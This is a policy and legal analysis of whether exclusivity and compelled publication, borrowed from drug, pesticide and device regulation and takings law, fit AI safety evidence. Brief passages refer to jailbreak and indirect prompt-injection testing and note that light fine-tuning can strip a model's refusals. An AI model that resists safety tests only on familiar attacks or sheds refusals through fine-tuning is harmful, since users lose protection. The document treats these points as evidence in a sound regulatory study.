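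The two system cards contain signs of this problem. OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. High refusal rates on those prompts are better evidence that the model can resist unfamiliar attacks. On September 9, OpenAI revised its card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model, since readers cannot tell this from the scores. Anthropic's card includes an appendix with the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam, a published set of difficult academic questions. The blocklist was presumably meant to stop the model from looking up answers online.

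A bar on reliance doesn't prevent contamination, because any developer's web crawler, including the originator's own, can pick up published questions by accident. A regulator can read the full test in confidence and publish a few sample questions, then release the rest when the developer retires the test. OpenAI has already retired two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models score too well for them to be informative. Publishing those questions would do OpenAI little harm, provided that they don't help anyone attack older models.

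### AI know-how needs no approval

A drug company that reads a rival's trial report may get an idea for a better drug, but it must still run its own trials and win approval before selling that drug. This takes years, and the regulator can refuse. An AI developer can apply a published training technique to the model it is working on now and release the model without anyone's approval.

Requiring approval for AI models would not stop a rival from using the originator's technique. The rival would use it to build a better model, test that model itself and submit its own results. Its application would contain nothing that belonged to the originator, so a rule against relying on the originator's test data would not apply. To enforce such a rule anyway, the regulator would have to work out where the rival's engineers got their ideas.

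Exclusivity protects a smaller share of the value of AI evidence than of drug evidence. A competitor's most valuable use of a successful drug trial is usually to get a copy approved, which exclusivity prevents. With AI evidence, a competitor may gain more from learning the method behind a good result than from the right to cite it.

### How drug companies respond to rivals' results

The United States has several times required drug companies to disclose more about their trials while keeping exclusivity in place. Studies of these changes give some idea of how much competitors learn from published evidence when they cannot rely on it to win approval.

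Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, examined what companies do when a competitor announces that it has abandoned a drug. He followed about 10,600 projects, each a drug paired with a disease, in phase II trials from 1997 to 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. He compared projects whose competitors had just announced bad news with similar projects whose competitors had not yet announced any.

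When a competitor's drug failed, companies became 23% more likely to drop a project that used the same biological mechanism. If the projects were also for the same disease, the rate at which companies dropped them more than doubled from its typical level of about 1.2% per quarter. The failure of a drug for the same disease with a different mechanism had no effect on average. Krieger estimated that if companies had not learned from these failures, they would have spent more than $2 billion continuing trials that they instead dropped.

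Rivals can react quickly when a competitor's drug fails. In the spring of 2018 Incyte announced that epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited a competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

In these cases the competitors often learned little more than that a project had ended. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, studied the effects of a 2007 law that required companies to disclose the design and results of clinical trials, including failed ones. They analyzed 24,608 yearly observations of company-sponsored projects from 2002 to 2012 and found that, after the law, companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones.

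The 2008 financial crisis could have caused a similar decline, so Hsu and colleagues compared diseases that the law affected to different degrees. Medical journals had been pushing academic researchers to register their trials since 2004, so the 2007 law released more new information about diseases for which companies ran most of the trials. Suspensions rose more for those diseases. Companies new to a disease reacted more strongly than experienced ones, as expected if they were learning from the published results. The comparison makes the crisis a less likely explanation, though other differences between diseases could still explain part of the result.

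Companies may also delay their own research to see what others find. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, models two companies with the same chance *p* of a successful trial, where *ρ* measures how closely their results are linked. The second company's chance falls to (1 − *ρ*)*p* if the first company fails and rises to *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*p* if the first succeeds.

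Suppose *p* is 40%, *ρ* is 0.5, a trial costs $30 million and a successful drug earns $100 million. A company that starts immediately can expect a profit of $10 million. If it waits and its rival fails, its own chance of success drops to 20%, so it skips the trial and saves its money. If its rival succeeds, its chance rises to 70% and its expected profit to $40 million. The rival succeeds 40% of the time, so waiting is worth $16 million on average. This example leaves out the costs of delay and competition, but it shows why companies may prefer to let someone else go first.

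Cunningham and colleagues tested the idea on a 2017 rule that strengthened the reporting duties. The share of unsuccessful phase II trials with reported results rose from 60% to 75%, while the share for successful ones rose from 85% to 92%. The median length of a phase II trial also rose, from about 700 days to about 900, but rising costs or changes in technology could explain that increase. The timing of new trials is better evidence. After the rule took effect, companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported, a pattern they had not shown before.

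Competition also affects what companies choose to disclose. According to *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, the approval of a competitor's drug makes a company 13% less likely to report its own trial results. However, Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) describes a study in which competition led companies to comply with disclosure rules more quickly. Those companies also made more extensive changes to their trials' stated objectives, which can make the results harder to judge.

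These studies are strong evidence that exclusivity does not stop competitors from learning, but weaker evidence that publication harms the originator, because none measures how much profit a company lost by publishing. A company may even benefit if its results lead a competitor to give up.

Frontier AI developers probably have at least as much to learn from each other as drug companies do. They build similar systems for many of the same customers, and Krieger found the strongest reactions in a similar situation. The drug studies may also understate what rivals could learn from AI successes. Hsu and colleagues point out that exclusivity limits how much a drug company can gain from the details of another's success, and AI developers would face no such limit.

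### The public benefit when rivals learn about safety

Know-how leakage costs the originator money, but it can make other companies' products safer. OpenAI reported that, in its internal tests, resistance to indirect prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This means the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a reduction of about 18 times. If other developers could copy the training method and come close to that result, their users would be better protected, but OpenAI would lose a selling point.

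Medicine offers some evidence that both the benefits and the drawbacks can be large. Hsu and colleagues found that after the 2007 law, patients taking drugs from the companies it affected most had fewer serious adverse events, but the number of active projects grew more slowly. They estimated the effects in years of life and health lost to disease. Better drug quality was associated with an 8.76% reduction in this loss for one group of diseases. For another group, they estimated that more investment could have reduced the loss by 8.27%, or 7.6 million years. Because the two percentages describe different groups of diseases, a drafter cannot subtract one from the other to get the law's overall effect.

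The main danger for AI is that developers will wait for each other's safety research without delaying their releases. A drug company that delays a trial also delays its drug, but an AI developer can release its model on schedule and add a better safeguard after a rival has paid to invent it. If every developer does this, the public gets fewer safeguards during the wait, even though each one spreads quickly once it exists. Exclusivity does not solve this problem, because it does not reward the developer for know-how that others copy.

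The case for publication differs from item to item. It is strong for incident records, since a developer that uses similar sandbox software can fix the same flaw, and the company that reported it loses little commercially. Hall and colleagues make a similar point about computer security, where designers learn what to avoid from published flaws. Elicitation methods are harder to judge. They help evaluators find dangerous abilities that a weaker test would miss, but they can also help a rival improve its product. The case is weakest for general training details, which may do more to make models capable than to make them safe.

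Hattingh proposes a legal clause that takes this public interest into account directly. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, though it could still redact that information to protect public safety or national security. The clause would cover elicitation methods and safeguard designs that a bar on reliance would leave secret, but the developer would have to disclose some know-how without getting any exclusivity to protect it.

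## Checking whether one AI developer could rely on another's evidence

A bar on reliance protects an AI developer only if a rival would otherwise use its evidence to win an official decision. For that to happen, three conditions must hold:

- the law requires the rival to prove that its product is safe;
- a regulator can refuse the product if the proof is inadequate;
- the rival can offer another company's evidence as part of its proof.

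The weedkiller case in the earlier examples meets all three conditions. EPA requires safety studies, can refuse to register the product, and has a procedure that lets company B cite company A's studies. If B could sell its weedkiller without EPA's approval, it would have no reason to cite A's studies. If EPA made every company run its own tests, B could not cite A's studies even without exclusivity.

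### Current AI law against the three conditions

The state laws in California and New York require disclosure but not approval before release, so B needs no approval for which it could cite A's tests. Federal policy does not require approval either. The June executive order behind the White House's testing framework explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In July, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

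The European Union comes closest. Its Code of Practice, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows a signatory to release a model only if the model's risks are acceptable. But the signatory makes that judgment itself, using criteria it has written. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can also send its full Model Report up to 15 business days late, with an interim report in the meantime.

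B can start selling its model without anyone's approval, but the Commission can step in afterwards. Its enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer that fears a recall has some reason to want good evidence, including evidence from other developers.

The Code is also voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

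### Why a generic drug can borrow evidence and a model usually cannot

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, so a small study of blood levels is enough for its maker to rely on the originator's trials. Separately trained AI models have no such common ingredient, because two training runs produce different weights even when the teams use similar methods. No existing short test can show that two models will behave alike wherever safety is at stake.

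Equal test scores do not show that one developer can rely on another's evidence. Suppose a biology test has 160 general questions and 40 about fixing failed laboratory procedures. Developer A's model answers 140 of the general questions correctly and none of the questions about failed procedures. Developer B's model answers 110 general questions and 30 about failed procedures correctly. Both score 70%, but B's model could be far more useful to someone whose attempt to grow a pathogen has failed.

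Evidence can go out of date even for the model it came from. Under the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, changes in how people use the model, a serious incident, and better testing methods. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A's tests may not support the safety of A's own model after more training, so they are much weaker evidence about a model that never had the same weights.

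The Code also requires developers to test a model with the tools and surrounding software they expect it to be used with. A's tests of a chatbot therefore provide little evidence about an agent that B lets run commands on a customer's network, even if both products use the same model.

Some evidence does not depend on the model. The Code's examples of "model-independent information" include literature reviews, records of past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews. Data on how people perform without AI can also be reused, and can be expensive to collect. Suppose A has 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with its model and another 100 attempt it with only the internet. The study costs $4 million, half of it for the internet-only group. B still has to test novices with its own model, but it could save $2 million by using A's results for the internet-only group, provided that its own participants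 and tasks were similar.

### Products that share something with the original

Borrowing is more plausible when B's product contains part of A's. The nearest equivalent to a generic drug is an unmodified copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If B hosts such a copy for its own customers, A's tests of the model's knowledge apply fully, but B would still have to test any safeguards that A runs on its own servers and does not include in the download. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft design and separately approves the manufacture of duplicates.

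B might instead fine-tune A's open-weight model (train it further on a smaller set of examples). In the EU, most companies that do this would gain nothing from A's evidence, because they have no duty to prove the model safe. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If A used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, B can use up to 10²⁵ before it takes on a provider's duties.

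Above that limit, a provider's ordinary duties cover only the modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. But if the model poses systemic risk, B must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A's evidence would then be valuable to B, but less relevant because B had retrained the model extensively. The amount of computing is a poor guide to how much of the evidence still applies, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A's refusal tests should no longer count after almost any fine-tuning by B, but its tests of dangerous knowledge may remain informative for longer.

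When B builds a product on A's closed model, much of A's evidence still applies because the model and many of its safeguards are A's, but B has to test any new tools and uses. A normally wants to sell B access to the model, so it has a reason to let B cite its tests. Exclusivity would give A extra bargaining power mainly when A also sells a product that competes with B's. The Code's safety duties fall on the model's provider, so B may have nothing to prove under the Code.

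Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, one. A developer that distills its own model knows both models well and can make a good case that the distilled one is no more dangerous than the original. A rival that distills the same model from its answers to customers has a much weaker case. The rival cannot inspect the original model's weights, and its own model may have learned the answers without learning when to refuse. It may also have learned dangerous skills from other training data.

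A shared safeguard is probably the best candidate for reliance between competitors. Suppose developers A and B both use the same classifier, a separate program that blocks harmful requests, and A has tested it on 10,000 such requests. It blocks 99%, so 100 reach the model. A's model refuses 95% of those and answers five. B's model refuses 60% and answers 40. B could cite A's result for the classifier, because the classifier checks the same requests in front of either model. B could not cite A's result for the whole system, because B's system answers eight times as many harmful requests.

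### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The Code already lets signatories use evidence about one model for another, to a limited extent. A signatory can do less work on a new model if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The existing model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

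- it was on the market before the Code's publication on July 10, 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report;
- the signatory has "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The reference model can belong to another company, but the requirement for visibility makes this difficult. Under the Code, a signatory is presumed to have enough visibility into any model it developed itself. For another company's model, the presumption applies only if the signatory has all the information it would need to carry out the full risk assessment, "including the model parameters" (the weights). The Code does not rule out a signatory with less access arguing that it knows enough, but the signatory would have to allow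 a wide safety margin for what it did not know.

Paying to use a rival's closed model therefore provides much less access than the Code describes. Downloading an open-weight model provides the weights but may not provide other information, such as how the developer's safeguards work. B also can't get the missing information from A's Model Report, because the AI Office keeps the full report confidential.

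The new model must then meet three conditions. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to make the new model materially more dangerous.

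Suppose the reference model scores 62% on a general benchmark, 41% on biology and 55% on cyberattacks. B's new model scores 60%, 41% and 63%. B may be able to claim similar safety for biological risk, but it needs a full assessment for cyberattacks.

For a risk that qualifies, B does not have to bring in outside evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, B can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. B must still evaluate the model itself and justify the comparison to the AI Office. But it no longer has to publish a summary of the Model Report, so this form of reliance can leave the public with less evidence.

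B also takes on a risk it does not control. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because of an incident at A, B has six months to find another reference model or complete all the work it skipped.

Exclusivity would add little to these rules. A developer with closed weights can already refuse to share them with a rival, which in practice lets it veto the use of its model as a reference. An open-weight developer can't do this, so exclusivity could stop competitors from using its model as a reference for some years. But it has already given away the model itself, which is worth far more than the saving on outside evaluators.

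The Code makes other uses of competitors' models much easier. A signatory does not have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A signatory may also have to update its own report after a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including a rival's. Unfavorable evidence about A's model can therefore count against B's model even if B has no access to A's weights, but B needs extensive access to benefit from favorable evidence.

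### Exclusivity for US medical devices

Two competing medical devices are seldom identical, so device law has had to address the same problem of comparison. The makers of many high-risk devices must get premarket approval from the FDA, based on clinical and other tests. Under 21 U.S.C. 360j(h)(4), once six years have passed since the FDA approved a device, it can use those tests to approve another company's device. The FDA's *Guidance on Section 216 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act* (2000) explains how this works. If the FDA approved company A's device on March 1, 2027, it could use A's tests to approve company B's device from March 1, 2033. Even then, it could not use A's manufacturing methods, product composition or other trade secrets for this purpose.

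B must explain in detail how A's results apply to B's device and why the two devices are similar enough. The less similar they are, the more testing B has to do. B does not see A's data, because the law lets the FDA use the data but does not authorize disclosure. The FDA planned to name A's application in its public summary for B's device, so that A would know when the agency had relied on A's data.

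Congress adopted the six-year period after trying two stricter rules. From 1976, the FDA could not use one company's application to establish the safety of another company's device. A 1990 law let the FDA use the data one year after it approved the fourth device of the same kind, so the first company could keep its protection indefinitely if few competitors followed it. The FDA never applied this rule, and Congress replaced it in 1997.

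The FDA must also publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data for each approved device. Congress allowed these summaries to be used as evidence for approving other devices, and that part of the statute mentions no six-year wait. As worded, the statute lets a competitor benefit from the published summary at once but makes it wait for the full data. Someone drafting a rule for AI might want the reverse, with publication giving rivals nothing they can rely on.

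The FDA expected the six-year rule to be most useful for its own decisions about whole groups of devices. It first used the rule for lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. Data from five applications approved in 1991 further supported the FDA's proposal to move the machines into a lower risk class. An AI regulator would similarly want to use many developers' results to set testing standards. A ban on relying on developers' data, with no exception for setting standards, would delay the regulator's learning as well as rivals' approvals.

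Most moderate-risk devices reach the market by a separate route, 510(k) clearance. B must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs in important ways, B needs data showing that its device is as safe and effective, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. B can use A's device as the predicate without getting A's consent or waiting for a set period.

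The great majority of AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorized came through this route. Suppose A's software detects 90% of strokes on brain scans. B can test its own software on its own set of scans and show that it detects at least the same share, with no higher rate of false alarms. B compares its product with A's but produces most of the evidence itself. This works because both products have the same narrow purpose, whereas people use a frontier model for almost anything. The EU Code deals with this range of uses partly by comparing models one risk at a time.

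A weakness of 510(k) is that a newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can accumulate. If each of five generations is one percentage point worse than the last, the fifth is five points worse than the original. The Code appears to prevent such chains among newer models, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment, which rules out any model that skipped part of it by relying on another.

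Device regulators are also working out how to handle software that changes after approval. A Senate discussion draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would let the FDA review software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

### Proposals to approve frontier models before release

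An approval system for frontier models would create the official decision that AI law now lacks. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes such a system, based on the FAA's certification of aircraft. A developer would need authorization before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer could release the model once the regulator had verified the results.

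Salvador defines approval regulation as approval based on experiments on the product itself. Under that definition, B could rarely use A's results unless both were selling the same model or component. He also wants the regulator to protect competition by keeping strict security over its information and staff, which is closer to secrecy than to exclusivity.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on November 10, 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) something close to a power to refuse a model's release. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the agency access to a covered model and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the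 government missed its deadline.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They could deploy a model only if they cooperated with the program in these ways, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on congress.wiki. Because the government would run the tests, exclusivity would have less privately funded evidence to protect.

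Other proposals go further. A bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders would require permits from a new federal department for work on advanced AI (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, that would require high-risk systems to be shown safe in isolated government testing facilities (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

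Two milder proposals would let officials stop a model only in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would instead make the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend such a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither power would create an approval that B could get by citing A's evidence.

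Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. If Congress adopts prior review, reliance is most likely to matter for modified models. The American AI Security Act would require another review before a developer deployed a substantially modified model. A company that had fine-tuned A's open-weight model might want the NSA to accept A's tests for whatever the fine-tuning had left unchanged. An exclusivity rule would have nothing to restrict unless the law or the agency's practice allowed such reliance.

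## Keeping compelled publication within the US Takings Clause

If Congress required AI developers to submit safety evidence for approval and then had it published, some developers would probably argue that the government had taken their property. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which also binds the states, allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. Exclusivity preserves some of the value that publication would otherwise destroy, and a court may also count it as part of what the developer gets in return for its evidence.

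### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it filed with EPA to register its pesticides. It kept the data under tight security because competitors could have used them. Under the 1978 amendments to FIFRA, EPA could release most safety studies to the public and, once exclusivity ended, rely on them to register competitors' products. Monsanto sued to stop both practices. A federal trial court ruled that both practices took Monsanto's property, and it barred EPA from carrying them out.

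The Supreme Court first had to decide whether data could be property. It looked to the law of Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, because the Constitution protects property rights but does not create them. Missouri protected trade secrets, and the Court added that a company can sell them or place them in a trust like other property. It held that the Takings Clause protected Monsanto's data to the extent that they were trade secrets under Missouri law. But a company loses this right if it discloses the secret to anyone who has no duty to keep it.

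A government can reduce the value of property without taking it. To decide whether a taking has occurred, courts usually weigh three factors, known as the *Penn Central* test after a 1978 case: the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it interferes with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". In Monsanto's case the Court found the last factor so strong that it decided the question on that factor alone. Monsanto's reasonable expectations depended on the law in force when it filed each study.

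| When Monsanto filed the data | The law at the time | Would EPA's later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of secrecy or exclusivity in FIFRA | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusivity for data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | Limited exclusivity, then payment; public disclosure of most safety data | No |

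Congress explicitly guaranteed confidentiality only in the middle period. A company could mark its trade secrets when it filed them, and EPA could not disclose them or use them for another applicant without the company's consent. Monsanto was entitled to rely on that guarantee. After 1978, it knew that EPA could publish its studies but chose to file them anyway to get its registrations.

The question was harder for data submitted before the 1972 guarantee. The Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not treat that as a promise of confidentiality. It reasoned that a company in such a heavily regulated industry had to expect that the government might later favor disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, noting that officials had kept such data confidential as a matter of policy. She thought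 the criminal penalty gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 guarantee did. The majority barely answered her, so a drafter should be wary of assuming that a takings claim always fails when a statute doesn't mention confidentiality.

### Arbitration and the claim for money

The U.S. Supreme Court also held that the trial judge should not have blocked the 1978 provisions. A company that thinks the federal government has taken its property can usually sue for compensation under the Tucker Act. If that remedy is available, a court will generally not stop the taking.

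However, Monsanto had to seek payment from the competitor through FIFRA's arbitration process before suing over EPA's reliance on its data. Suppose EPA relies on a study that Monsanto filed in 1975, and the study's market value falls by $8 million. If the arbitrator awards Monsanto $8 million, the government has taken nothing. If the award is $5 million, Monsanto can claim the other $3 million from the government.

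No one had yet arbitrated over Monsanto's data, so the Court declined to decide whether the arbitration scheme was constitutional. The scheme also covered only the EPA's use of one company's data to evaluate another company's application. FIFRA provided no payment for publishing a study, so a company seeking compensation for disclosure would have to bring a claim under the Tucker Act.

The trial judge saw no public benefit in disclosure, because EPA's approval and the product label already assured people that a pesticide was safe. The Supreme Court left that judgment to Congress, adding that disclosure lets people check EPA's decisions and assess risks specific to how they use a product. The same reasoning would support publishing AI safety evidence, so a developer is unlikely to win by arguing that publication serves no public use.

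### The losses that exclusivity would leave

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the data were valuable as property because they gave Monsanto an advantage over competitors who could not use them, and that "disclosure or use by others" would destroy this advantage. It did not matter that Monsanto could still use the data to develop products or win approval in other countries.

According to a footnote, the government may be taking a trade secret if it makes it easier for a competitor to register a product or lets the competitor use the data to improve its own technology. But if published data reveal harmful side effects and customers stop buying the product, the lost sales are not a taking, because customers value the product less for reasons unrelated to a competitor's gain.

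Suppose a regulator publishes an AI developer's safety evidence. The developer then loses $40 million because customers learn that its safeguards fail, and $10 million because a rival copies its testing method. Under this footnote, only the $10 million could support a takings claim, so the developer has no right to compensation for the harm to its reputation, however large.

Exclusivity would prevent the loss from reliance but not the loss from leaked know-how. If the originator's loss matched the rival's savings in the earlier examples, exclusivity would leave a possible claim of $600,000 for the routine safety tests and $1.8 million for the new elicitation method. No court has calculated compensation this way, but the method follows from the Court's treatment of arbitration awards, which reduce a claim by the amount of the loss they cover.

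Exclusivity would also leave the originator exposed to competitors abroad. Justice O'Connor pointed out that EPA's internal use of a study can weaken the company's position in the United States but does not affect its foreign markets. Publication reaches competitors everywhere and can reveal a developer's research plans.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Appellant*, government lawyers argued that FIFRA had added to Monsanto's protection by giving it exclusivity and a right to payment. Without the statute, any competitor could have copied Monsanto's unpatented pesticides without running any tests. This is a good answer to a complaint about reliance but a weak one to a complaint about disclosure, because without FIFRA Monsanto could have kept its studies secret. Similarly, exclusivity would give an AI developer a new right, but compulsory publication would end the secrecy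 it now has.

### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

Companies have seldom persuaded a court that a disclosure law is a taking of their trade secrets. Their main success is *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England and Puerto Rico. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to list the added ingredients in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that this "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking.

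The companies had spent millions of dollars developing their formulas, and their most successful brands were worth billions. They had tried to work out each other's formulas by chemical analysis and failed. Massachusetts did not dispute that a published list would make the formulas much easier to work out. Two of the three judges ruled for the companies, but for different reasons.

Judge Juan Torruella applied all three *Penn Central* factors. He found that the companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy and could suffer a very large loss, but thought this alone might not be enough. He decided the case on the remaining factor, the character of the law. Massachusetts would destroy the trade secrets entirely, and it had to show only that doing so might benefit health. He noted that Minnesota made companies report only certain harmful substances, and that Texas collected full lists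 but kept trade secrets confidential. The companies had complied with both laws.

Judge Bruce Selya thought most of this analysis was unnecessary. He read *Monsanto* to mean that if an owner reasonably expects its trade secret to stay secret, the government must pay for disclosing it, however good the reason. He also saw no principled reason to exclude trade secrets from the "per se" rules, which require payment for some takings without any balancing of interests. Torruella objected that Selya's approach would cast doubt on many existing disclosure laws, including the federal law on industrial chemicals.

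Under Torruella's approach, a legislature writing a law on AI evidence can improve its chances by showing that publication will reduce a serious danger and by publishing no more than it needs to. Under Selya's, it would have to pay even if it had a better reason for publication. Judge Kermit Lipez dissented but agreed with Torruella on the three-factor test, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2004). Two of the three judges therefore favored balancing.

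The case also differed from Monsanto's in timing, because the tobacco companies sued before handing over their lists, while Monsanto complained about data it had already filed. Torruella and Selya agreed that a company that files its secrets without a promise of confidentiality loses its claim to them. Developers who want to challenge a publication law therefore have a strong reason to sue before their first filing is due.

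### Trading a license for a secret

Monsanto argued that the government could not make it give up its property in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. Lawyers call such a demand an unconstitutional condition. Under this argument, if the government has to pay when it takes a trade secret directly, it should not be able to avoid paying by refusing a license to anyone who keeps the secret.

The U.S. Supreme Court replied that Monsanto received the economic advantages of registration in exchange for its data. A company that voluntarily files data to gain them suffers no taking if it knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto could also choose not to register a pesticide in the United States and sell it only abroad.

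Later decisions have narrowed this reply. In 1987, in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission*, the Supreme Court described a pesticide registration as a "valuable Government benefit" but held that permission to build on one's own land was not one. In *Philip Morris*, Torruella thought that selling a legal product was more like building on one's land. Massachusetts gave the tobacco companies only permission to keep selling, whereas Monsanto received a registration under a system that included paid data licensing and a period of exclusive use for new ingredients.

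Torruella thus counted exclusivity as part of the exchange that made FIFRA's disclosure rules acceptable. His opinion is the best support in the case law for pairing exclusivity with publication, but it is only one judge's opinion and does not bind courts elsewhere.

The Supreme Court returned to *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a federal program that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The Court rejected the government's argument that growers accepted this condition by choosing to sell raisins. It read *Monsanto* as a case about companies that disclosed safety information in exchange for a license to sell dangerous chemicals, and held that selling raisins was not a special government benefit. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court indicated that the government can usually make reasonable health and safety inspections a condition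 of a permit or license. That gives compelled publication only limited support, because publishing a company's secrets is more intrusive than inspecting its premises.

*Horne* supports arguments on both sides when applied to AI developers. A government can point to the developers' own system cards, which report that some frontier models can help people make weapons or break into well-protected networks. A developer can reply that most people use the same models for ordinary work, and that it was free to sell them before the legislature required a license. The government's position is stronger the more closely the published evidence relates to the dangers that justify the license.

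Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, reports that several scholars think a company has no takings claim if the statute never promised secrecy. Others think that requiring a company to give up trade secrets for a license is an unconstitutional condition.

### xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013

Elon Musk's xAI is making these arguments against AB 2013, a California law on training data. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used, including its sources, the kinds of data and whether it contains personal information. It covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

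*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) describes xAI's two takings claims against California's law. xAI argues that publication would be a per se taking because it would destroy the company's trade secrets or, alternatively, that the law is a taking under the *Penn Central* test. It also argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague. Exclusivity would not address the compelled-speech claim.

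On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction that would have blocked enforcement against the company while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's complaint too general and abstract to show it was likely to win, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers. xAI also had not shown that its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on a law that requires detailed disclosure of an identifiable secret.

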